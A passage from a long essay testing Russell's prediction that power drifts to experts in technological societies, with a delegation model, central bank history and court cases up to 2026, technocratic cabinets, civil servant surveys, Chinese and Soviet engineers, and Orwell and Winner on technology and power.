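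The most the public can learn is whether the answer is below or above 0.3, which reduces its average loss to 0.031. A dividing line at 0.5 would not work because the public would choose 0.25 or 0.75, and an expert who knew that the answer was 0.45 would want 0.55 and would lie to get 0.75, the closer of the two. Three or more credible categories are impossible with this much bias.

Wouter Dessein's *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) compares listening to an expert with letting the expert decide. If the public in this example lets the expert decide, the rule is always 0.1 too strict and the loss is always 0.010, about a third of the loss from listening. If the public keeps the final decision, it avoids this small bias but loses most of what the expert knows. In this example, letting the expert decide is better than listening whenever the bias is small enough for the expert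 to say anything credible.

The public can do slightly better still by delegating with a ceiling of 0.9. The expert then chooses freely unless the right answer is above 0.8, in which case the rule is 0.9. This reduces the average loss to 0.0087. The ceiling never makes the public worse off, because the rule would always be 0.1 away from the right answer without the ceiling, and is at most 0.1 away when the ceiling applies.

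The same calculation for larger biases gives a best ceiling of 0.9 for a bias of 0.1, 0.8 for a bias of 0.2, and 0.7 for a bias of 0.3.

| What the public does | Bias 0.1 | Bias 0.2 | Bias 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the expert | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Listens, then decides | 0.031 | 0.061 | 0.083 |
| Delegates fully | 0.010 | 0.040 | 0.090 |
| Delegates with the best ceiling | 0.0087 | 0.029 | 0.054 |

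At a bias of 0.3, the expert favors a stricter rule so strongly that no advice is credible, and fully delegating the decision is worse than making it without the expert's information.

Russell was therefore right that power tends to pass to experts, but this may happen because the public is sensible rather than helpless or lazy. Even a public that could make every decision itself would do well to delegate many of them. His critics are right that delegation need not be all or nothing. Limiting the expert's mandate helps at every level of bias in the table, and it helps most when the expert's interests are furthest from the public's. At a bias of 0.3, the public should not leave the expert with unlimited power, but it can still benefit from the expert's knowledge by setting a stricter limit.

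### Can the public take the power back?

In the example, the public knows exactly how biased the expert is. In practice it has to guess, and a biased expert has good reason to seem impartial.

The public also has to know when an expert has broken the limit. This is fairly easy if people can see the results, as when a parliament gives a central bank a target for consumer prices. It is much harder with reactors. Suppose the law allows one serious accident in every 100,000 years of operation. A plant ten times as dangerous would still have about a 99.6% chance of running for forty years without one, so voters could learn almost nothing from a perfect safety record about whether the regulator had kept to its mandate.

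The public needs the right to take back the authority it gives to experts. Dahl distinguished delegating authority from giving it up permanently, as people would under guardianship, where only a revolution could recover it. He thought the few officials who made decisions about American nuclear weapons were still under political control, formally and to some extent in reality.

But a legal right may be slow to use. In *Trump v. Mazars* (2020), a case about Congress's attempt to get a president's financial records, the Supreme Court told judges to consider, among other things, whether such a demand was narrow enough and how much it would burden the president. The Niskanen Center's *Investigating the investigators* quotes a warning that going to court can undermine a congressional investigation even when the law is on Congress's side.

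Taking power back can also leave the public worse off. If the only choice is between delegating fully and deciding uninformed, the public in the example should put up with any bias below about 0.29. An expert who understands this can bias decisions by nearly that much without giving the public good reason to step in. But suppose the public could find out for itself whether the right answer was above or below 0.5. Its average loss from deciding alone would fall to 0.021, and it should then put up with a bias of only about 0.14. Being able to find this out halves the bias the expert can get away with, even if the public never has to do so.

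People may find it hard to keep independent knowledge of a subject once an expert is in charge of it. Michels noticed that after a few years hardly anyone in a party could replace its full-time officials. A parliament that stops employing its own engineers could become similarly dependent on its nuclear regulator. It could still repeal the regulator's mandate, but it would then have to guess how strict the rule should be.

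## Has government passed to experts since Russell wrote?

If technological societies drift toward rule by experts, then in the century since *Icarus* experts should have come to make more of the important decisions, and elected governments should have found it harder to take those decisions back. The second change matters more, because a sensible public would delegate a good deal to experts anyway. Money and credit are a fair test, since Russell chose the example himself.

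### The Bank of England in 1946 and 1997

When Russell wrote, private shareholders owned the Bank of England, and its governor, Montagu Norman, was a merchant banker who had left Cambridge after a year. Power then moved toward politicians, the opposite of what Russell expected. In 1946 the Labour government bought out the shareholders and gave the Treasury a legal right to direct the Bank. The Treasury has never formally used that right, but for half a century it hardly needed to, because chancellors of the exchequer made the final decisions on interest rates. In May 1995, for example, the governor, Eddie George, wanted to raise rates and the chancellor, Kenneth Clarke, a barrister by training, refused. The economy soon slowed, inflation did not surge, and most observers decided that Clarke had been right.

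On 6 May 1997, five days after Labour won an election, the new chancellor, Gordon Brown, announced that the Bank of England would set interest rates. Labour had promised in its manifesto to free monetary policy from "short-term political manipulation", but had not said that ministers would give up the decision. A committee of nine, most of them economists, now votes on the rate. The Treasury can take back control in "extreme economic circumstances" if Parliament approves within 28 days, but no government has tried to do so.

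Brown let the Bank of England set interest rates, but the chancellor still sets the inflation target. It has been 2% a year since 2003, and the governor must explain in a public letter if inflation misses it by more than one percentage point. Elected politicians in New Zealand control the central bank's goal even more visibly. Parliament told the bank in 2018 to care about employment as well as prices, and a new government reversed this in 2023. In the United States, Congress requires the Federal Reserve to pursue maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates, but the Fed itself decided in 2012 that "stable prices" meant inflation of 2%.

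The European Central Bank has the most freedom of the four. It chose its own definition of stable prices and changed it in 2021. Its independence rests on a treaty that the member states can amend only unanimously. It has also used its position to influence matters well outside its mandate. In August 2011, while investors were selling Italian government bonds, the bank's president and his designated successor, Mario Draghi, wrote to the Italian prime minister asking for changes to pensions, wage bargaining and public-sector pay. The bank began buying Italian bonds a few days later.

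### Why politicians gave up interest rates

The usual argument for independent central banks would apply even if ministers understood monetary policy perfectly. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott published it in 1977, and Robert Barro and David Gordon later simplified it. Russell would probably have said instead that politicians gave up control of monetary policy because they did not understand it.

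Suppose a government gains 4 units from each percentage point of unexpected inflation, because a surprise briefly creates jobs before an election. Inflation of *x*% does *x*²/2 units of harm, whether or not people expect it. Whatever people expect, the government does best by choosing 4%, where the harm from slightly more inflation equals the gain from the added surprise. Workers and firms can work this out, so they expect 4% and set wages to match. The inflation then surprises nobody and creates no extra jobs, but it still does 8 units of harm. If the government instead hands the decision to a banker who puts no value on surprises, people expect no inflation and get none.

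The country gains in this example because the banker's aims differ from the minister's, even though the banker knows nothing that the government doesn't. In the safety rule example, a difference in aims was a drawback the public accepted to get the expert's knowledge.

Politicians also had this idea long before central banks employed economists. As the Supreme Court recounted in *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the American revolutionaries printed so much money to pay for the war that their currency became almost worthless. Congress responded by backing a bank whose directors answered only to private shareholders. That was about fifty years before the first American railways, so scientific technique can hardly have been the cause.

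### Did independent central banks work?

In 1992 Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti published an index of how independent central banks were in law. They scored sixteen features of each bank's statute between 0 and 1, such as how long the governor serves, who can dismiss the governor, and how easily the government can borrow from the bank. In the 1980s Switzerland scored 0.68, West Germany 0.66, the United States 0.51, Britain 0.31 and Japan 0.16. Later researchers extended the index to most of the world and found that the average rose from roughly 0.4 in the 1980s to roughly 0.6 by the 2010s. Much of the increase came in the 1990s, when former communist countries wrote new banking laws and western European countries prepared for the euro.

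The index exaggerates the change, because a government can ignore the law. Argentina's central bank was legally independent when President Cristina Fernández de Kirchner forced out its governor in 2010 for refusing to hand over foreign reserves. Cukierman and his co-authors themselves found that in developing countries the legal score did little to predict inflation, and that how often governors lost their jobs predicted it better.

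In 1993, Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared sixteen rich countries over the period from 1955 to 1988. Inflation averaged 7.6% a year in New Zealand, which had the least independent central bank, and about 3% in West Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent ones. Growth and unemployment were no worse in countries with independent banks, so independence seemed to lower inflation with almost no harm to the economy.

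Sixteen countries is a small sample, though, and they differed in other ways. The economist Adam Posen argued that a financial industry strongly opposed to inflation could produce both an independent central bank and low inflation. Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron found in 1997 that legal independence explained very little about inflation once they allowed for other differences, such as openness to trade and past inflation. British inflation had also fallen below 3% before Brown gave up control of interest rates.

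If Posen is right, central bankers keep their independence only while people with political influence want low inflation. Their power would then depend on their supporters at least as much as on their knowledge.

### Can a president dismiss a central banker?

In August 2025 President Donald Trump tried to fire Lisa Cook, one of the seven governors of the Federal Reserve. He cited an allegation that Cook had claimed two homes at once as her main residence on mortgage documents in 2021, before she joined the Fed. She denies fraud and argues that Trump wants to force the Fed to cut interest rates. No president had tried to fire a governor in the Fed's 111-year history. Governors serve fourteen-year terms, and the law allows a president to remove them only "for cause".

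On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that Cook could stay in office while her lawsuit continued. The majority ruled on the narrow ground that she had a right to notice of the charges and a chance to answer them. It also held that courts can review a president's reasons, that "cause" requires something substantial, and that the for-cause protection is constitutional. But it did not decide whether the mortgage allegation would amount to cause, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026).

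Trump could therefore try again with a better procedure. The White House set up a committee of inquiry of the president's chief economic adviser and two other Trump appointees. In November Cook's lawyer called it "a façade" for a decision already made and said Cook would not appear, according to ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026). The administration has scheduled the hearing for 14 December, according to Talking Points Memo's *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won't Attend 'Unfair Hearing'* (2026).

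The case shows only that a president alone cannot quickly take back control of interest rates. The public may still be able to do so through Congress. The majority wrote that Congress could allow presidents to remove governors at will, which would take only an ordinary law. Presidents also choose new governors and the chair, though replacing a majority can take a long time because governors serve fourteen-year terms. The Fed employs hundreds of economists, but a president does not have to put one in charge of them. The last two chairs, Jerome Powell and Kevin Warsh, trained as lawyers.

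Americans have abolished a central bank before, despite its expertise. In 1832 President Andrew Jackson vetoed a bill to renew the charter of the Second Bank of the United States, then easily won re-election, and the country had no central bank for almost eighty years. The Supreme Court blamed Jackson's campaign against the bank in large part for the financial panics that followed. That is debatable, since the Second Bank had helped to bring on the panic of 1819, and Britain had panics in 1825 and 1866 even though it had a central bank.

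Turkey's experience suggests that a government can easily take power back from experts, but at a high economic cost. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan dismissed three central bank governors between 2019 and 2021, and the bank then cut interest rates while prices were rising fast. Official inflation passed 85% in October 2022. Erdoğan still won re-election in May 2023, but then appointed more conventional economists, who had raised the main interest rate from 8.5% to 50% by March 2024. No law forced him to change course, but he needed people whom lenders would trust, and this gave the economists some power even though he could dismiss them.

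### Did people notice the inflation of 2021 to 2023?

Russell said of central bankers that "if they are mistaken very few people will know it". In the year to June 2022, American consumer prices rose by 9.1%. Annual inflation peaked that October at 10.6% in the eurozone and 11.1% in Britain. For much of 2021 the Fed had described inflation as transitory, and it kept its main interest rate near zero until March 2022, when inflation was close to 8%. Everybody who bought food or petrol knew something had gone wrong. Some well-known economists had also publicly warned of inflation, including Summers in February 2021.

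Russell's remark therefore looks wrong for a mistake this large, although people who know that prices are rising may not know whether the central bank is to blame. Ben Bernanke, a former Fed chair, and the economist Olivier Blanchard concluded in 2023 that energy prices, food prices and shortages had caused most of the early surge in US inflation. If so, raising interest rates sooner would have prevented only part of it, and even experts found it hard to say how much.

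In 2024 governing parties lost support in nearly every rich democracy that held a national election, but the central bankers who had set interest rates generally kept their jobs. In May 2022, with US inflation above 8%, the Senate confirmed Jerome Powell for a second term as chair of the Federal Reserve by 80 votes to 19.

In 2021 Philip Lowe, the governor of Australia's central bank, repeatedly suggested that interest rates would probably not rise until 2024, and many people took out mortgages with this in mind. Rates began rising in May 2022. The mistake was easy to see and to trace to one man, and in 2023 the government declined to reappoint him. It replaced him with his deputy, Michele Bullock, so experts still set the rates.

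Britain also kept its system. In 2022 more people were dissatisfied than satisfied with the Bank of England, for the first time since its surveys began in 1999. Liz Truss, who became prime minister that September, had proposed reviewing the Bank's mandate, but she resigned within weeks, after her tax cuts caused a crisis in the bond market. The Bank then asked Bernanke, a former central banker, to review its forecasting. He found, among other things, that some of the Bank's software was badly out of date, which the public could hardly have discovered for itself.

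### Cabinets without politicians

Experts have occasionally run whole cabinets in Europe, which gives them much more power than setting interest rates does. McDonnell and Valbruzzi (2014), in *Defining and classifying technocrat-led and technocratic governments*, counted 24 governments led by technocrats in 27 European Union democracies between the Second World War and June 2013. They called a government fully technocratic if most of its ministers were technocrats and it could change policy rather than just keep things running until an election. Only six qualified, though three of those came in the last ten years of that period. Such cabinets were very rare, since these countries had many hundreds of governments in that time.

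They also tended to be brief. The table lists ten of the best-known governments under prime ministers without a party, including several that took office after McDonnell and Valbruzzi's count.

| Prime minister | Country | In office | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamberto Dini | Italy | 1995–96 | 16 |
| Gordon Bajnai | Hungary | 2009–10 | 13 |
| Jan Fischer | Czech Republic | 2009–10 | 14 |
| Lucas Papademos | Greece | 2011–12 | 6 |
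| Mario Monti | Italy | 2011–13 | 17 |
| Plamen Oresharski | Bulgaria | 2013–14 | 14 |
| Dacian Cioloș | Romania | 2015–17 | 14 |
| Brigitte Bierlein | Austria | 2019–20 | 7 |
| Mario Draghi | Italy | 2021–22 | 20 |
| Ľudovít Ódor | Slovakia | 2023 | 5 |

These governments lasted about a year on average, which is not unusually short for Italy, where governments since the war have survived for little more than a year. More importantly, elections returned party politicians to power in all ten cases, although in Greece and Bulgaria a caretaker governed for a few weeks or months first. Monti, an economist, formed his own alliance for the 2013 election and won about a tenth of the vote. Draghi resigned after three of the parties in his coalition refused to support him in a confidence vote. Giorgia Meloni, who led the only large party that had stayed in opposition, won the election that followed.

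These governments could not have taken office without politicians either. McDonnell (2013), in *The rise of governments led by technocrats in Europe*, points out that technocrats govern with the consent of mainstream parties. The parties often want somebody to share the blame, and are most likely to give up the premiership during a recession or a scandal. Comedini, in *From Crisis to Technocracy*, studied twelve eurozone countries during the debt crisis and found that only the three worst affected, Greece, Italy and Portugal, turned to technocrats between 2011 and 2015.

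Vittori (2023) describes technocratic cabinets and ministers as on the rise in Europe. This may be true, but they were rare to begin with. Alexiadou and Gunaydin (2018) note in *Commitment or expertise* that western European governments have historically given few top ministries to technocrats.

Some of the technocrats' decisions outlasted their time in office. Monti's government raised the retirement age, and later Italian governments made exceptions but left most of the reform in place. But his ministers needed a parliamentary majority to pass the reform, and repealing it would also require one.

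### What the senior civil servants thought

Civil servants stay in their posts when ministers leave, and they could govern without ever joining a cabinet. The political scientist Robert Putnam thought they largely did. In *The Political Attitudes of Senior Civil Servants in Western Europe* (1973), he asked whether there could "really be much doubt who governs our complex modern societies", and wrote that permanent officials were responsible for the vast majority of policy initiatives.

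Four years later, in *Elite Transformation in Advanced Industrial Societies*, Putnam (1977) tested a narrower claim, that people with technical training govern differently from other officials. According to earlier writers on technocracy, the technocrat thinks that technique should replace politics, distrusts politicians and popular participation, regards social conflict as a misunderstanding, and cares more about output than about who gets it. Putnam pointed out that nobody had shown that technicians actually think this way.

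In 1970 and 1971 Putnam interviewed about a hundred senior civil servants in each of Britain, West Germany and Italy, chosen at random from the top two grades of the domestic ministries. He asked about their work, social conflict and the society they hoped their grandchildren would live in. He also used a questionnaire to measure their tolerance for politics and their elitism. He compared officials trained in natural science or engineering, in social science, and in law or the humanities.

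Technicians were still a minority. About one official in six had studied natural science or engineering, and about one in five had studied social science, mainly economics. Most of the rest were lawyers or, in Britain, graduates in subjects such as history and classics.

The natural scientists and engineers fitted the description fairly well. In Britain, 46% of them agreed that technical considerations should count for more than political ones, compared with 22% of those trained in law or the humanities and 18% of the social scientists. In Germany, a third of the officials belonged to a political party, but only one in eleven of the scientists and engineers did. The social scientists in both countries were the opposite of technocratic. They liked politics, thought conflict was real and often useful, and cared about equality. In Britain, 54% of the natural scientists scored high on elitism,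 compared with only 9% of the social scientists.

These percentages come from very small groups. The British sample contained eleven social scientists, so 9% of them is one person. Only eight of the Italians had studied natural science or engineering. The Italian social scientists did not fit the pattern, since 93% of them put technical considerations first. Putnam suggested that this was because many had really studied business. The German social scientists were unusual too, as many were Social Democrats whom Chancellor Willy Brandt's government had recently brought in.

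Even so, the results fit Russell's suspicion in *Power* that people who learn their trade on machines make cold rulers, at least for engineers. They fit less well with his assumption that experts would act together. Putnam found that technicians agreed that policy should be rational but had no reason to agree on which policy was rational. He also thought that scientists' power might be limited because they disliked politics and were not very good at it.

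Putnam measured attitudes rather than power. An official's opinion of politicians doesn't show whether she does what they ask or gets her own way. His evidence that power was shifting came from scattered case studies and from what leaders had studied. In American cabinet and subcabinet posts, for example, law degrees outnumbered doctorates by seven to one in 1930 but by less than two to one in 1970.

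### Engineers in the Chinese leadership

If degrees were a good measure of expert rule, China would have come closer to it than any other large country. In 2002 all nine members of the Politburo Standing Committee, the small group at the top of the Communist Party, had studied engineering or, in one case, geology.

| Party congress | Members of the Standing Committee | Trained in engineering or geology |
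|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 6 | 0 |
| 2002 | 9 | 9 |
| 2007 | 9 | 8 |
| 2012 | 7 | 2 |
| 2017 | 7 | 1 |
| 2022 | 7 | 3 |

The wider leadership changed almost as quickly at first. Cheng Li and Lynn White, who study Chinese politics, found that technocrats rose from 2% of the full members of the party's Central Committee in 1982 to about half in 1997. Deng Xiaoping was retiring the old revolutionaries and wanted younger, better-educated people. Many of the best-educated party members of the right age were engineers, because China had modelled its universities on Soviet ones, and engineering had been safer to study under Mao than law or economics.

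The share then fell as a generation that had been able to study other subjects reached the top. It partly recovered in 2022, when President Xi Jinping wanted China to depend less on foreign technology. The new Politburo, the larger body from which the Standing Committee comes, included Yuan Jiajun, who had helped to run the crewed space programme, and Li Ganjie, a nuclear engineer. A steady drift toward rule by experts would not have reversed for fifteen years, so it seems more likely that the party was promoting the kinds of people it wanted at the time.

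Most of these leaders had also spent decades as party officials. Xi has a degree in chemical engineering but never made a career of it, and his authority does not come from his technical knowledge.

Song Jian, an expert on missile guidance, had a great deal of influence over Chinese policy at a time when the Standing Committee contained no engineers. Around 1980 he used mathematical methods from his field to project China's population a century ahead. The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh has shown how his projections helped persuade the leadership to limit most couples to one child. The leaders could not check his equations, and many of the country's social scientists had lost their positions under Mao and were poorly placed to challenge them. The policy lasted until 2015. It is one of the best examples of the knowledge gap giving an expert power, and counting leaders' degrees would not have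 revealed his influence.

### American agencies lose ground

Much of the expertise in the United States government is in agencies that write detailed rules under broad laws. From 1984, courts accepted an agency's reading of an unclear law if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended this practice in June 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Herring fishermen had objected to a rule that made them pay for government observers on their boats, although the law did not clearly require them to. The Court held by six votes to three that judges must decide for themselves what a law means. Judges can still give weight to an agency's experience, and Congress can still explicitly give an agency discretion.

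In her dissent, Justice Elena Kagan gave the example of deciding whether a particular chain of amino acids counts as a "protein" under the law on medicines. A biochemist at the drug regulator seems better placed to decide that than a judge. The day before the ruling, the Court had published an opinion on air pollution that confused nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, with nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, a mistake it soon corrected.

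But the question is partly about what Congress meant, and a biochemist has no special knowledge of that. The ruling takes power from one group of unelected experts and gives it to another, since most people cannot check a judge's reading of a statute either. The ruling also does not always hurt experts in government. The Supreme Court relied on it when it refused to let the president alone decide what counted as cause for removing Cook.

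On the day that Cook kept her job at the Federal Reserve, agencies overall lost independence from the president. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court ruled six to three that Trump could fire a member of the Federal Trade Commission, which polices competition and consumer protection. He had fired her because her service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, although the law allowed removal only for misconduct or neglect. The ruling overturned a precedent from 1935. The Congressional Research Service considers the Fed, for the moment, the only exception to the rule that presidents can remove the heads of agencies at will.

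Chief Justice John Roberts argued that voters need to know whom to blame. He denied that making agencies independent had ever led to "a promised land of technocratic governance", saying that it often only made them more obedient to Congress. Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied in dissent that nuclear energy, the money supply and chemical hazards call for judgement and expertise as well as loyalty to whoever is in office.

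Both had a point, but neither showed that voters would gain much control. A voter who dislikes one of the trade commission's rules can now blame the president, but she has only one vote with which to judge the president on that rule, the economy, foreign policy and everything else.

### How much of this is drift?

Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result in *Slaughter*, described a "ratchet effect". Congress can delegate a power by a simple majority if the president signs the law. If a later president wants to keep the power, Congress needs two-thirds of both houses to override a veto and take it back. This is the best reason to expect delegation to become permanent, and it does not depend on how hard the subject is. The effect mainly favours presidents, now that they can dismiss most of the experts.

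Experts can lose a power if the law granting it expires. The charters of the first two Banks of the United States ran for twenty years, so each bank needed a new law to survive, and neither got one. Congress gave the Fed's regional banks twenty-year charters in 1913, but made them permanent in 1927. That small change is the kind of drift Russell feared, because the Fed's opponents now have to pass a law to close it, whereas Jackson only had to veto the bill renewing the second Bank's charter.

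Russell's forecast has held up best in monetary policy. More countries leave interest rates to specialists than in 1931, and in the eurozone no national electorate can regain control of them without leaving the currency or persuading all the other members. Elsewhere, most of the change is delegation that a legislature could still reverse. Technocratic cabinets were reversible too, since parties installed them and elections replaced them. American agencies have lost power since 2024, and the decline in the number of engineers among China's leaders after 2007 doesn't suggest a lasting rise in rule by experts there.

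All of this evidence concerns formal powers and jobs, which are easier to count than influence. Counting them misses the influence officials have when ministers approve whatever they propose. Song Jian's influence is known only because somebody later reconstructed how the decision was made. The public record could therefore understate the drift considerably, although nobody has shown by how much.

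## Does advanced technology put power in fewer hands?

Russell expected the organisations of a technological society to merge until one oligarchy controlled nearly all of them. For that to be an oligarchy of experts, the experts must hold power themselves rather than just work for the people who do. Russell considered the Soviet Union the most complete example of a scientific society, so if engineers were powerful anywhere, they should have been powerful there.

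### Engineers on trial

In 1928 Soviet prosecutors put 53 mining engineers and technicians on trial for sabotage and treason. The secret police had made up the supposed conspiracy in the coalfield around Shakhty. Solomon's *Shakhty Trial* describes six weeks of hearings in a Moscow hall, with film cameras, a hundred journalists and a different audience every day. Although 23 defendants insisted they were innocent, the court convicted all but four of the 53, and the state executed five.

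The charges included wasting capital, lowering quality and raising costs. These things happen in any badly run mine, and hardly anybody in the audience could have told a mistake from sabotage. The public's ignorance made the experts easy to frame, whereas Russell thought it protected them.

In November 1930 Soviet prosecutors accused a group of prominent engineers and economists of forming a secret "Industrial Party" to overthrow the government. No such party existed. The foreword to the English trial record, reproduced as *Wreckers On Trial* (2022), describes the accused as "highly-placed and trusted public servants". They did hold high posts, but Stalin controlled the police, the courts and the newspapers.

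Stalin also prevailed in technical disputes. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Stalin's Collision Course With 20th-Century Technology*, he judged large projects by their size, and engineers who pointed out the flaws in his reasoning risked arrest as "wreckers". The government shot one of these engineers, Peter Palchinsky, in 1929.

The chief defendant in 1930, Leonid Ramzin, was an authority on boilers. The court sentenced him to death, but the government sent him to prison instead, where he went on designing boilers. Stalin called off the campaign against engineers in 1931, by which time, Solomon writes, they "had been tamed". Ramzin won a Stalin Prize in 1943. Soviet industry needed people like him, which probably saved his life but gave him no power. Engineers' fear outlasted the campaign. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers' *Vault 1955 Soviet Engineers* (1955) describes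 engineers leaving factory operations for teaching or administration to avoid responsibility.

Some historians give Soviet experts a larger role. *Science as Co-Producer of Soviet Polity* (2020) argues that scientists and engineers helped lay the foundations of the state in the 1920s, direct Stalin's industrialisation and design later reforms. *Technology and Society under Lenin and Stalin* (Bailes, 1978) traces the origins of the Soviet technical class. More than three quarters of the Politburo members of the 1960s and 1970s, including Leonid Brezhnev, came from that class.

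But the party had largely created this class. From 1928 it sent young workers and communists to technical colleges so that it would have its own engineers. *Stalin and the Making of a New Elite, 1928-1939* describes how they won dramatic promotions after Stalin's purges removed the people above them. Much like China's engineers later, they rose because the party trusted them. The same class produced many of the best-known dissidents, including the physicist Andrei Sakharov, who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb. The government banished him to the city of Gorky in 1980.

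### Oppenheimer loses his clearance

The United States treated J. Robert Oppenheimer, its most famous weapons scientist, far more gently, but it overruled him too. Oppenheimer had directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. After the war he chaired the committee of scientists that advised the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency in charge of nuclear weapons. In October 1949 the committee advised against a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. Three months later President Truman ordered the work to go ahead.

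In December 1953 the government suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance, citing his past communist associations and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. A three-member board found him loyal but recommended two to one against restoring his clearance, with its only scientist dissenting. In June 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission agreed by four votes to one, and its only scientist also dissented.

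A weapons physicist who cannot see the latest designs soon stops being an expert on them. The government could therefore take away part of Oppenheimer's expertise as well as his position. It could also manage without him, because other physicists, especially Edward Teller, were eager to build the bomb.

Oppenheimer kept his job as director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, a private research centre. Its trustees re-elected him that autumn, although one of them was Lewis Strauss, who had led the case against him as the commission's chairman. Palchinsky had no private employer to go back to. Experts served the people in power in both countries, but only the Soviet Union's rulers controlled everything an expert depended on.

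### Does American policy follow the rich?

If experts mostly serve others, they may serve the rich. For *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Gilens and Page collected 1,779 survey questions, asked between 1981 and 2002, about whether Americans favoured a particular change in federal policy. They estimated support for each change among people in the middle of the income distribution and among those at the 90th percentile, whom they called affluent. They also recorded which major interest groups supported or opposed each change, and whether it happened within four years.

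The views of average citizens made almost no difference to whether a policy change was adopted once the views of the affluent and of interest groups were taken into account. A change that one in five affluent Americans supported had an 18% chance of adoption, compared with 45% for one that four in five supported. For average citizens, the chance stayed near 30% regardless of how many supported the change.

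*When do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) uses the same data to compare what majorities of the rich and the middle class wanted. The two majorities agreed in 1,594 cases (89.6%). In the other 185, the rich got their way 98 times (53%) and the middle class 87 times (47%), a gap that could easily be due to chance.

The middle's 87 wins are a weaker refutation than they seem, because most proposals fail whoever supports them, and 67 of those wins came from opposing proposals that failed. The share of proposals that became policy, calculated from Branham and colleagues' counts, is more informative.

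| Majority in favour | Proposals | Adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Neither group | 616 | 23% |
| Middle only | 78 | 26% |
| Rich only | 107 | 37% |
| Both groups | 978 | 39% |

A change that only the rich wanted passed almost as often as one both groups wanted, while a change that only the middle wanted passed only slightly more often than one neither group wanted. This looks more like Gilens and Page's result than a coin toss, although it rests on only 185 disagreements. Support in the two groups differed by an average of only 11 percentage points in these cases, and the rich did not always want conservative policies. For example, they favoured allowing the abortion pill RU-486, which the middle opposed.

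The pattern also appears in Europe. *The Rich Have a Slight Edge* (Persson and Sundell, 2023) examined about 3,000 proposals in thirty European countries. On average, policy matched the preferences of 57.1% of high-income citizens, 55.1% of middle-income citizens and 53.7% of low-income citizens. The gap was no larger in countries with more inequality or looser rules on campaign money. Party may matter more than income, at least in the United States Senate. *The Party or the Purse* (Lax, Phillips and Zelizer, 2019) studied 49 Senate votes and concluded that other researchers had overstated the influence of the affluent.

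None of this research measures the power of experts. Gilens and Page's affluent households earned about $146,000 a year in 2012 dollars, so they included many engineers but also car dealers. Gilens and Page saw no reason to think that rich people understood food stamps or unemployment insurance especially well. Their results are evidence that money brings some influence, but they don't show whether knowledge does. They also treated the two decades as a single period, so they could not show whether influence became more concentrated as technology advanced.

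### Costly weapons and cheap ones

George Orwell proposed a more direct link between technology and power in his October 1945 essay "You and the Atom Bomb". He argued that despotism tends to flourish when the dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make, and that ordinary people have a chance when it is cheap and simple. By this rule, tanks, battleships and bombers favour tyrants, while rifles, longbows and hand grenades favour the public. Orwell credited the musket with helping the American and French revolutions succeed. He feared that the atomic bomb would leave two or three super-states in charge of the world and deprive everyone else of the power to revolt.

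The novelist Aldous Huxley (1947) had a similar fear. In *Science, Liberty and Peace*, he wrote that in 1848 a sporting gun was a match for a soldier's musket, and a barricade of carts and paving stones was enough protection against cavalry. A century later, no rebels could fight an army with tanks and aircraft.

Orwell's example is awkward because most of the revolutions of 1848 failed. In June of that year, thousands of Parisian workers had muskets and barricades, and the army crushed them in four days. Japan is another problem for his rule. Portuguese traders brought guns there in 1543, and local smiths were soon making them in large numbers. The warlords who used them best unified the country within about sixty years, and its new rulers disarmed the peasants and brought gunmaking under control. Even when muskets are cheap, it is expensive to drill and feed ten thousand musketeers.

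Orwell was right that few governments would have nuclear weapons. Only nine do today, although several are democracies. But he was wrong that the weapons would prevent revolt. They give a state great power over other states, but they don't help it put down a revolt by its own people. France tested its first bomb in the Algerian desert in 1960 and lost Algeria two years later. The Soviet government had more than 25,000 warheads when it collapsed in 1991.

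Huxley thought people could still resist in ways that better weapons would not help rulers suppress, such as Gandhi's campaigns of non-violent disobedience. Some evidence supports him. The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan found that 53% of major non-violent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 succeeded, compared with 26% of violent ones. But Chenoweth later found that the success rate of non-violent campaigns had dropped to about a third in the 2010s, and AI surveillance may reduce it further.

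### Technologies that need a commander

Somebody has to control nuclear weapons, even if the weapons don't help a government control its own people. In "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" (1980), the American political theorist Langdon Winner distinguished technologies that require a particular kind of authority from those that merely suit it, and nuclear weapons were his clearest example of the first kind. A country that has them needs a strict chain of command, whatever its politics, because a mistake or a theft could be catastrophic. In the United States, only the president can order their use. Solar panels are an example of the second kind. They suit local control, but a large company can own a field of them just as easily.

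Winner also described a tomato harvester that researchers at the University of California developed in the 1940s and later improved. It cost more than $50,000, so it made sense only on large farms. California had about 4,000 tomato growers in the early 1960s and about 600 by 1973, though the total crop grew. The machine made small farms much harder to keep going, but it did not strictly require large ones, since neighbours could have shared a harvester.

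Friedrich Engels, Marx's collaborator, argued in 1872 that railways and cotton mills need authority under any social system. He was probably right, but authority inside a technical system need not extend beyond it. Signalmen have to follow the timetable, but a railway can enforce that without owning newspapers. Winner thought such authority could spread, though. If power stations ran on plutonium, for instance, fear of theft might persuade governments to spy on the stations' workers and perhaps on other citizens. The technology would then be a reason for more central power, but governments and courts would still have to decide how much.

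### From the printing press to the internet

Early printing fits Orwell's idea fairly well if one applies it to persuasion instead of weapons. A printer in the early sixteenth century needed only a press, some type and a few workers, and dozens of German towns had one, so Martin Luther's pamphlets spread faster than the Church could suppress them. But cheap printing helped dissenters most where power was already divided. The ruler of Saxony protected Luther, while Chinese emperors had lived with printed books for centuries without losing control of their subjects.

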